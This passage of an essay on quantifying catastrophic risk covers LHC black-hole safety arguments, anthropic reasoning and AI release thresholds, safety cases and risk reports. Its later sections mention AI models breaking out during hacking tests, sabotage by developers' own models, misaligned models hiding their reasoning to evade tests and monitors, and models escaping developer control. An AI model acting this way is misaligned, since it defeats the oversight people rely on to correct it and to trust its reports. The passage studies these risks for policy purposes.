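They then calculated how fast a neutral black hole would grow, which depends on the crossover distance, beyond which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to do serious damage. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, neutral black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop them, but astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years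 old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every possible crossover distance.

Giddings and Mangano made pessimistic assumptions throughout. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside stars. With seven dimensions of space and time, for example, a black hole would need at least six billion years to consume the Earth, but no more than about 80 million to consume a white dwarf. They also assumed that cosmic rays consist mainly of heavy nuclei, which would make fewer black holes.

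Incoming cosmic rays lose energy in a strong magnetic field, so the argument needs massive white dwarfs with weak fields. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a critical account of the legal and scientific dispute, points out that the argument depends on eight particular stars. Astronomers had published a lower mass for at least one of them. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide a further check, but only if enough cosmic rays are light particles or if neutrinos from space behave as expected.

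### Survivorship bias and the date of the Earth's formation

The Earth's survival may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because no observer can find a fatal disaster in their own planet's past. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that even if a disaster sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years, a few lucky planets might still produce astronomers, and those planets' histories would be as free of such disasters as ours.

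One way to avoid this survivorship bias is to look at objects whose destruction we would have survived. None of the other planets in the solar system has turned into a black hole or strange matter, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. The white dwarfs serve the same purpose. This method doesn't work for vacuum decay, which spreads at the speed of light, so we could not see it destroy a distant star before it destroyed us.

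For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed. If sterilising events arrive at random, once every τ billion years on average, a region of space escapes them for *t* billion years with probability

e^(−*t*/τ)

Suppose that equal numbers of habitable planets would form 5 and 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and that τ is 1 billion years. A region is then about 55 (e⁴) times as likely to survive to the earlier date as to the later one. Observers take equally long to evolve on either kind of planet, so about 98% of them would live on the early ones.

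The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late if sterilising events were common. Using a model of when habitable planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that such events strike a region less than once in 2.5 billion years (95% confidence) or 1.1 billion years (99.9% confidence). An earlier safety report had suggested that natural collisions would cause such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

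The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the formation date gives no evidence about disasters that destroy only existing planets. A black hole that passed through this part of space before the solar system existed would not have stopped the Earth from forming later. His objection largely does not affect the argument about vacuum decay. He also pointed out that under the most cautious assumptions in the earlier report, the factor of 1,000 falls to ten, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion per year.

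### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković and colleagues extended the argument to disasters that humanity might survive. Suppose intelligent life could evolve on 2,000 planets. A giant volcano erupts on half of them, and life survives one eruption in ten. Observers then appear on 1,100 planets, 100 of which had an eruption. If the observers treat that frequency as the chance of an eruption, they get one in 11 instead of one in two, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5.

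The factor grows as survival becomes less likely, and it has no limit for an event that nobody survives. Ćirković and colleagues call the unobservable part of the record the anthropic shadow. They criticised CERN's safety report for relying on the survival of the solar system as evidence of safety.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because long survival is itself evidence that the danger is low. An invented example shows how the two effects combine. In each period, the chance of an eruption is one in two in a dangerous world and one in 11 in a quiet world. In both worlds, life has a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. Observers look back over 11 periods and find a single eruption.

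| Evidence | World it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | Quiet | 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that life survived | Dangerous | 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | Quiet | 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues focus on the evidence in the middle row. The chance of surviving an eruption cancels out, so the combined result is the same as for a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses.

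The dispute is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Thomas imagines a Martian whose life never depended on Earth's volcanoes. She could clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, and people on Earth have the same information about the planet's history. Thomas concedes that part of his argument is contentious, because philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence when the number of observers depends on chance.

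If Thomas is right, Tegmark and Bostrom did not need the formation date. They could then apply the zero-failure bound to the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay, which implies, at 95% confidence, that it happens less than once in 4.5 billion years. This is stricter than their limit of once in 2.5 billion. The dispute matters much less for black holes, because white dwarfs could have vanished without affecting anyone on Earth.

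### The chance that the argument is wrong

Physicists have published no probability for a black hole disaster at the LHC. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), however, Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of an argument. Ord and colleagues express the difficulty as a formula, in which *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the safety argument is sound:

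P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*)

Suppose a safety report puts P(*X*|*A*) at one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Then

P(*X*) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about 1,000 times the stated figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Lowering the stated figure to 10⁻⁴⁰ would hardly change the total.

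Ord and colleagues used retraction rates to estimate roughly how often arguments are flawed. Journals retract about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one study estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if papers in every journal received as much scrutiny as those in the best ones. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, but a paper can be seriously wrong and never be retracted.

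An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

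The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. A risk analysis for RHIC, a collider at Brookhaven in the United States, used about 30 steps to put the chance of a strangelet disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom said its safety case had survivorship bias. Ord and colleagues count this as a demonstrated flaw, but if Thomas is right, it was not a flaw.

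"Probing the Improbable" supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. Since a disaster could kill 6.5 billion people, its probability could be no higher than about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The paper found no basis for assuming so low a figure and called for more analysis before the LHC started.

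That demand is fair, but a flaw in a safety argument does not make the disaster likely. Even if astronomers had the wrong ages for all eight white dwarfs, a black hole would still have to form, fail to evaporate, lose its charge and stay in the Earth. The probability of disaster given a flaw could easily be far below 0.15%. However, any estimate of that probability is a judgement and cannot be derived from the cosmic ray record.

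Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments, each of which still supports the conclusion if the one before it fails. If three independent arguments each had a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. However, a shared mistake about gravity could undermine more than one of them. Another shared mistake would help the safety case. If physicists are wrong about the quantum theory behind evaporation, they are probably also wrong about black holes losing their charge, and the Earth and the Sun can stop black holes that stay charged.

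### How small a risk is small enough

Before RHIC opened in 2000, two groups of physicists used the survival of the Moon and the observed rate of exploding stars to set an upper bound on the risk from strangelets. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, accepted their bounds for the sake of argument and asked why anyone found them reassuring.

One group put the probability of disaster below two in 100 million over RHIC's ten years, called this limit "safe and stringent", and said that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were at that limit, the chance of destroying the Earth over that time would be 63%. The other group said that even a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group withdrew the remark, lowered the limit to about one in 100,000 and declined to say what risk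 was acceptable.

Kent multiplied each upper limit on the risk by the six billion people then alive. Two in 100 million becomes up to 120 expected deaths, and one in 100,000 becomes up to 60,000. He thought the true risk might well be zero, but anyone who relies on the limit alone has to be willing to run the experiment at that level of risk. He was sure that no government would approve a collider certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a CERN safety panel called the multiplication "absurd".

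The limits based on the Moon were also weaker than they looked. They correspond to the rate at which cosmic rays would have created an average of one dangerous strangelet there, but the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving at that rate. The zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is three times that rate.

To find a better risk threshold, Kent turned to British rules for nuclear waste, which limit the yearly risk of an event that might kill about five people to one in a million. The world's population is roughly a billion times that number, so the equivalent limit for a global disaster is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Kent lowered this to 10⁻²² by counting the lives of future generations.

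Some people involved in collider policy preferred to compare the risk with that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Kent put at about one in a billion per year. He replied that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that many more die naturally. He gave more weight to the objection that his calculation left out the benefits of research, which might eventually save lives. But then physicists would have to argue that the benefits justify the risk, instead of calling it negligible.

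Kent's threshold may be impossible to demonstrate. By the formula for flawed arguments, a safety case with a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong could support a risk of 10⁻¹⁵ only if the chance of disaster when the case was wrong were less than one in a trillion. His advice to agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it, is easier to follow. CERN did not follow that advice for the LHC. Four of the five physicists who wrote its 2008 safety report worked in its own theory division, and Mangano had also co-written the main paper on which the report relied.

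### A settled theory and a natural experiment

The argument for the LHC's safety is nevertheless unusually strong, partly because it relies on well-tested physics. To grow dangerous, a black hole must pull in matter from distances much larger than itself. At those distances, either the ordinary laws of motion and gravity apply or the extra-dimensional theories make definite predictions. Giddings and Mangano could therefore calculate limits on its growth without knowing what happens inside it.

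Cosmic rays also provide a natural experiment, which AI developers lack. Physicists knew in detail how the natural collisions differed from the LHC's. When the difference in speed turned out to matter, they could look for stars dense enough to compensate for it and calculate how much longer the Earth would last than a white dwarf.

*The Black Hole Case* treats it as suspicious that CERN's main safety argument changed from black hole evaporation in 2003 to cosmic rays in 2008. The change would be a bad sign if CERN had given up the first argument, but Ellis and colleagues still defended it in the 2008 report and added one that works even if black holes never evaporate. The complaint about the report's wording is more justified. The report said that black holes "present no conceivable danger", but the paper it relied on, by Giddings and Mangano, found only that there was no risk "of any significance",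 and spent dozens of pages analysing a hypothetical danger.

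## Release thresholds for frontier AI tested against each method

CERN never said how large a risk it would have accepted from the LHC, and most AI companies have not put a number on the risk they accept either. They test what a new model can do and add safeguards if it reaches a capability threshold.

### What current thresholds say

Ziosi and colleagues found that companies apply these thresholds differently. Meta prohibits releasing or further developing a model that reaches one. Anthropic and OpenAI attach specific safeguards to each threshold. Both approaches use capability as a proxy for risk, although risk also depends on who uses the model and how well others can defend themselves.

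*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted mainly from other high-risk industries. The best policy, Anthropic's, scored 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving outsiders anything to measure. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy.

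The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, requires them to model and estimate risks with state-of-the-art methods but does not specify them. According to Ziosi and colleagues, an estimate can be a range of probabilities or just a word such as "moderate". The code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that attackers get around. If an estimate could be ten times too low, for example, a company with a risk threshold of one in 10,000 would need an estimate below one in 100,000. Ziosi and colleagues found that company policies often omit the margin.

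California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which an AI model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. The law counts any "foreseeable and material" risk of such an incident as catastrophic, without specifying how probable a risk must be to count as material. It is therefore unclear whether a one-in-10,000 chance would qualify.

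SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety policy. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own policy, though the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to write vague policies, which are hard to break.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated four catastrophic risks in words. It called the risk of sabotage by the company's own models "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons low "but with substantial uncertainty". The report uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, and Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition in separate documents.

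### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Many developers now assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a company can argue that releasing its model changes little. European transport regulators use a similar principle, that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing ones. The marginal risk argument is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model that adds no danger would give up its benefits without protecting anyone.

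Risk can build up when many companies make the same argument one after another. Ziosi and colleagues list several baselines in use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. A baseline that includes the latest models rises with every release. If each new model is 10% riskier than the one before, the risk is almost ten times as high after 24 releases. Critics compare this to a frog that stays in water as it is slowly heated to boiling.

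Total risk can also be high when every company's marginal risk is zero. Suppose three companies offer models that give equally good help with a weapon. Withdrawing any one model would make no difference, because criminals could use the other two. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its model adds no risk, even though withdrawing all three would remove the danger.

Anthropic tries to address this by also assessing "absolute risk", the risk if every AI developer had models and practices like its own. In the example, this would include the risk from all three models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy, each risk report must cover both kinds of risk and explain why the company is continuing. Anthropic therefore does not automatically have to stop when absolute risk is high. In February the company concluded that its work passed "a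 societal cost-benefit test", partly because staying in business allowed it to do other useful things.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and biology

Anthropic's higher threshold for biology and chemistry, called CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace the extremely specialised experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise need. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but described the judgement as much less clear than for earlier models. In November it reached the same decision about Mythos 5.2.

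The evidence came partly from trials in which scientists used the model on research projects for 16 hours. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. In one project on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no plan had ever scored more than three out of ten for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

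Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the threshold, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic knew what result would have counted as crossing it. He expected someone to eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and doubted that these tests would give advance warning.

Simple arithmetic supports the concern about a sudden jump. Suppose a weapons project has ten steps, all of which must succeed. If the team succeeds at each step half the time, the whole project succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds about once in nine attempts, and at 90% about once in three. A moderate improvement at each step can therefore make a nearly hopeless project realistic. Tests of the separate steps would show that improvement earlier than a test of the finished plan, provided the testers had identified the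 right steps.

The trials were also small. Even if each of the 16 participants counts as an independent trial and none produced a workable plan, the zero-failure bound is 17%, so up to one in six similar participants might have succeeded. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the decision about the previous model, noted that Anthropic depended heavily on tests with human participants. To the reviewers' knowledge, the company had introduced no new automated test for this threshold since May. Human trials take time to organise, which limits how many a company can run before each release.

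### A threshold of one in 10,000 a year

A numerical threshold would make the required evidence easier to specify. A hypothetical rule might let a company release a model only if the chance of its causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people is below one in 10,000 a year. This is lenient by some standards. The British nuclear waste rule that Kent used, scaled in proportion to the number of deaths, would give a limit of about one in 200 million. If 30 models were each exactly at the hypothetical limit, the combined chance of a disaster would be about 0.3% a year.

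By the zero-failure bound, a company would need about 30,000 system-years without a disaster, where a system-year is one comparable model in use for one year. With 30 such models in use at a time, this would take 1,000 years. Counting user-years instead does not reduce the time needed. For a model with 100 million users, the same limit is one in a trillion per user-year, which would require three trillion user-years, or 30,000 years of use.

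The other methods avoid the wait, but each needs an input that is hard or impossible to get.

| Method | What it would have to supply | Could anyone obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free use | 30,000 comparable system-years | No, since developers replace models within months |
| Mathematical proof | An exact definition of the disaster and every route to it | Only for narrow properties of software |
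| Fault trees and event trees | Number of attempts, and how often safeguards fail separately and together | Partly, since companies can test safeguards but cannot count future attackers |
| Precursor analysis | A complete record of near-accidents, with a conditional accident probability for each | The record, with stronger reporting rules; the probabilities only by judgement |
| Expert elicitation | Experts who are well calibrated at about one in 10,000 | Not in time for a release decision |
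| Extreme value theory | A long record of deaths in smaller accidents with the same causes | Not for deaths, but perhaps for money lost to cyberattacks |
| Forecasts of query risk | The number of harmful outputs, and the chance that each leads to the disaster | The number, for familiar kinds of input; the chance only by judgement |
| Natural experiment | A natural process that has already done what the model would do | None is known |
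| Any of these | The chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk if it is | Only by judgement |

Fault trees look promising because a company can measure how often its safeguards fail by attacking them thousands of times. But it would also have to show that no single trick defeats them all, and it would still be guessing how many groups will try to cause the disaster. If ten groups a year tried with a model's help, each attempt's chance of success could be no higher than one in 100,000 to keep the risk within the limit. Five independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten would achieve this. If one trick defeats all five once in 1,000 attempts, however, the yearly risk is about 1%, or 100 times the limit.

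In precursor analysis, the conditional accident probabilities of a year's near-accidents must add up to less than one in 10,000. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models in 2026. If all four had involved one model in one year, their average conditional accident probability would have to be below one in 40,000. Nobody has a basis for choosing between one in 40,000 and one in 4,000. The method could still show that a model fails, even without an exact figure. If every credible analyst put one of those incidents at one in 1,000 or more, the model would be at least ten times over the limit.

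Experts' estimates fall on both sides of the limit. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and a group of concerned experts put it at 25%. If the risk is constant over 75 years, those figures are about one in 75,000 and one in 260 a year. The sceptics might also give a much higher figure for a disaster that kills 1,000 people, since far more events could cause one. Averaging the estimates would not settle the matter, because a single high estimate can determine the result. If nine experts say one in a million and a tenth says one in 100, the average is about one in 1,000.

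Forecasts of query risk leave a similar gap. A model forecast to produce 50 harmful outputs a year meets the threshold only if each output has less than a one in 500,000 chance of leading to the disaster, and no laboratory test can measure that chance.

The possibility of a flawed argument matters less here than it did for the LHC, because the limit is much higher. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the yearly risk is 1% when it is wrong, this adds one in 100,000 to the yearly risk, a tenth of the limit. But arguments about AI safety are probably wrong more often than that. If the chance were one in ten, the addition would be one in 1,000, ten times the limit.

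Anthropic has already found one false assumption of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's February risk report had listed such filters among the protections behind its rating. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the added danger may have been slight. But any probability calculated in February that assumed the filters covered all traffic would have contained an error that a more precise calculation would not have revealed.

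### Numbers and words

Paté-Cornell argues for putting numbers on risks because nobody can consistently compare risks described only as "small" when deciding where to spend limited money. Verbal assessments also tend to ignore connections between events. Her example is three storms that met off the coast of Maine and did far more damage together than they would have separately. An analyst who writes down a joint probability has to decide how strongly the events are connected.

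Numbers also show how large a change is. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Readers cannot tell whether the company thought the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold. Stelling and colleagues similarly point out that outsiders can see when a company relaxes an explicit threshold. Without an explicit threshold, the company sets one implicitly when it decides that its safeguards are good enough.

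The main argument against numbers is that they can look far more reliable than they are. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score hides uncertainty, especially when people use it to compare very different risks. The study that put the chance of losing control of AI between 11.3% and 14.4%, for example, used only opinions as inputs. A range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty may be useless for a decision. If an estimate runs from one in a million to one in 100, it cannot show whether the risk is above or below a threshold of one in 10,000.

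Analysts can also adjust the estimate to support a decision someone has already made. In the fault-tree example, a company that wants to release its model could halve the estimated risk by assuming five attacks a year instead of ten, and nobody could prove the new figure wrong.

Verbal thresholds have this weakness too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons to cover only models that replace scarce human experts, leaving out other ways a model might help. He expects AI companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it if the model is obviously dangerous. This flexibility can lead to good decisions, but the threshold then no longer determines them. When someone fits a number to a decision, a critic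 can at least compare the two versions of the calculation and see which input changed.

### Separating ignorance from probability

Some researchers would rather describe ignorance directly than express it as a probability. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the approach with a six-sided die. One side has a star, two are blank, and you haven't seen the other three.

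One of the die's six sides is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6. Two sides are known not to have one, so at most four do, and Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, and it narrows as you see more sides.

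For AI, Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to one: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe (*C*), the strength of the evidence against it (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief is then *C*, and Plausibility is 1 − *N*. Ignoring *I* gives a single probability of *C*/(*C* + *N*).

| | *C* | *N* | *I* | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with full knowledge | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
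| Expert with almost none | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

Both experts would give a probability of 25%, but more research could completely change the second expert's answer and could hardly change the first's. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

This is a clearer way to report what is known, but a company still needs a rule for deciding whether to release a model, and somebody has to choose how that rule treats ignorance, because the three numbers don't settle it. If the rule required Belief below one in 10,000, a model that nobody had studied would pass, since there would be no evidence against it. If the rule required Plausibility below one in 10,000, the company would need almost complete evidence that no disaster could happen, and probably no new model would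 pass.

In robust decision making, analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for one that works reasonably well whichever future occurs. A company might compare an immediate release, a delay and a restricted release in futures where its safeguards work and in others where they fail. It would not need to estimate how likely each future is, but it could easily leave out the one that matters. Ziosi and colleagues say the method is widely used in planning for climate change and disasters but is largely untested for AI.

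### Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

British safety regulators combine numerical limits with a duty to keep reducing risk. A company whose risk falls between the upper limit for unacceptable risks and the lower limit for broadly acceptable ones must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". This means adding any safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the danger it removes.

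A company can follow this rule without knowing the absolute risk when a safeguard is effective and easy to implement. For example, disconnecting a hacking test from the internet takes very little effort and would have prevented the break-ins of 2026, so Anthropic did not need to know the probability of a catastrophe to see that the test should be disconnected.

Whether an expensive safeguard is worth buying depends on how likely the disaster is. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and halves the risk of a disaster that would kill 1,000 people. If the yearly risk is one in 10,000, the safeguard saves an average of 0.05 lives a year, at $200 million per life. If the risk is one in 100, it saves an average of five lives a year, at $2 million per life. US government agencies commonly spend more than $10 million to prevent a death, so by that standard the safeguard looks like poor value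 at the lower risk and clearly worth buying at the higher one.

The duty to reduce risk also cannot replace the upper limit, because a model may still be too dangerous to release after a company has added every practicable safeguard. Somebody still has to decide what level of risk is intolerable and judge whether the model exceeds it, and the same evidence is missing.

### Staged release

A company can also limit how much harm a mistake would do. Anthropic sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 to the general public as Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version. If Anthropic has misjudged the model's abilities in biology, far fewer people can exploit the mistake than if everyone had Mythos.

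A restricted release provides less evidence about a wider release than it seems to. If 1,000 organisations use a model for three months without an incident, the zero-failure bound is 0.3% per organisation. At that rate, a million users could still have up to 3,000 incidents in three months. The company also chose the early users partly because they were unlikely to misuse the model, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how people it would have turned away would behave.

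Staged release works best for harms that grow with the number of users and that a company can stop by withdrawing the model. It does little against a model that escapes its developer's control, which could happen before any customer has access. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced models internally first, and that little is known about how they decide to do so. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has a model more capable than Mythos 5 that it plans to use only internally. Keeping the model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but a threshold that applied only to public release would not cover it.

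### Safety cases and their critics

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why a system should be safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, and gives evidence for each step. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases formally since 1965. For an AI model, the developer might argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain it, or that it would not try to cause harm. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their policies.

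The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the risk from misaligned models into numbered claims. As Mowshowitz describes it, each part of the risk is the chance that a kind of misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. This has the form of a calculation, but Anthropic gives its estimates in words rather than numbers. It calls severe misalignment that is widespread and undetected "very unlikely", and considers the resulting harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

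A reader could accept both of Anthropic's claims and still conclude that the model was far above the limit of one in 10,000 a year. If "very unlikely" means 2% and safeguards fail 40% of the time, the chance of unchecked misalignment is 0.8%. The model would then meet the limit only if such misalignment had less than a one in 80 chance of killing 1,000 people within the year.

Several of the claims also depend on one another. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do, and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A model that could hide its reasoning might evade both the tests before release and the monitors afterwards. This is a common-cause failure within the argument, and adding tests that the same model could evade would not remove it.

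Mowshowitz objects most strongly to the claim that the report considers enough threats. The report lists eight ways a misaligned model might do serious damage and explains why each is unlikely. He argues that Anthropic prepared for those eight, so its success against them is poor evidence about threats that aren't on the list. He would give the list more weight if the company had designed its defences without seeing it. Still, because the report numbers its claims, he can say exactly which step he rejects, which would be much harder if it gave only a rating of "low".

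Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that most AI safety cases concern a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test engines by firing birds into them, but the safety case for an engine rests mainly on design decisions made years earlier. An equivalent case for an AI model would begin before training and explain, for example, why the developer chose data and methods that were unlikely to produce a deceptive model. It would continue until the model was withdrawn.

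They also describe a published template that uses test results as direct support for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without arguing why the results justify it. This step from test to real use was a problem for every method in the table, and a safety case is supposed to set out the reasoning behind it for others to inspect.

A more basic objection is that a safety case starts from its conclusion. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that building a case for safety is bad for developers' judgement, so they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues agree that a badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision already made. But they say a proper one requires developers to collect evidence about risk throughout the work, including evidence against release.

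Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the method suits such a fast-changing technology. Engineers developed it for mature systems whose hazards they understood well, and an argument that covers only known hazards may give false confidence about unknown ones. The through-life approach would help with hazards that appear during development, but it could not make the list of hazards complete.

It would also leave the developer writing the case for its own product. An outside reviewer has more reason to look for hazards the case leaves out. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, could have ordered an external review of the August report, but according to Mowshowitz it did not.
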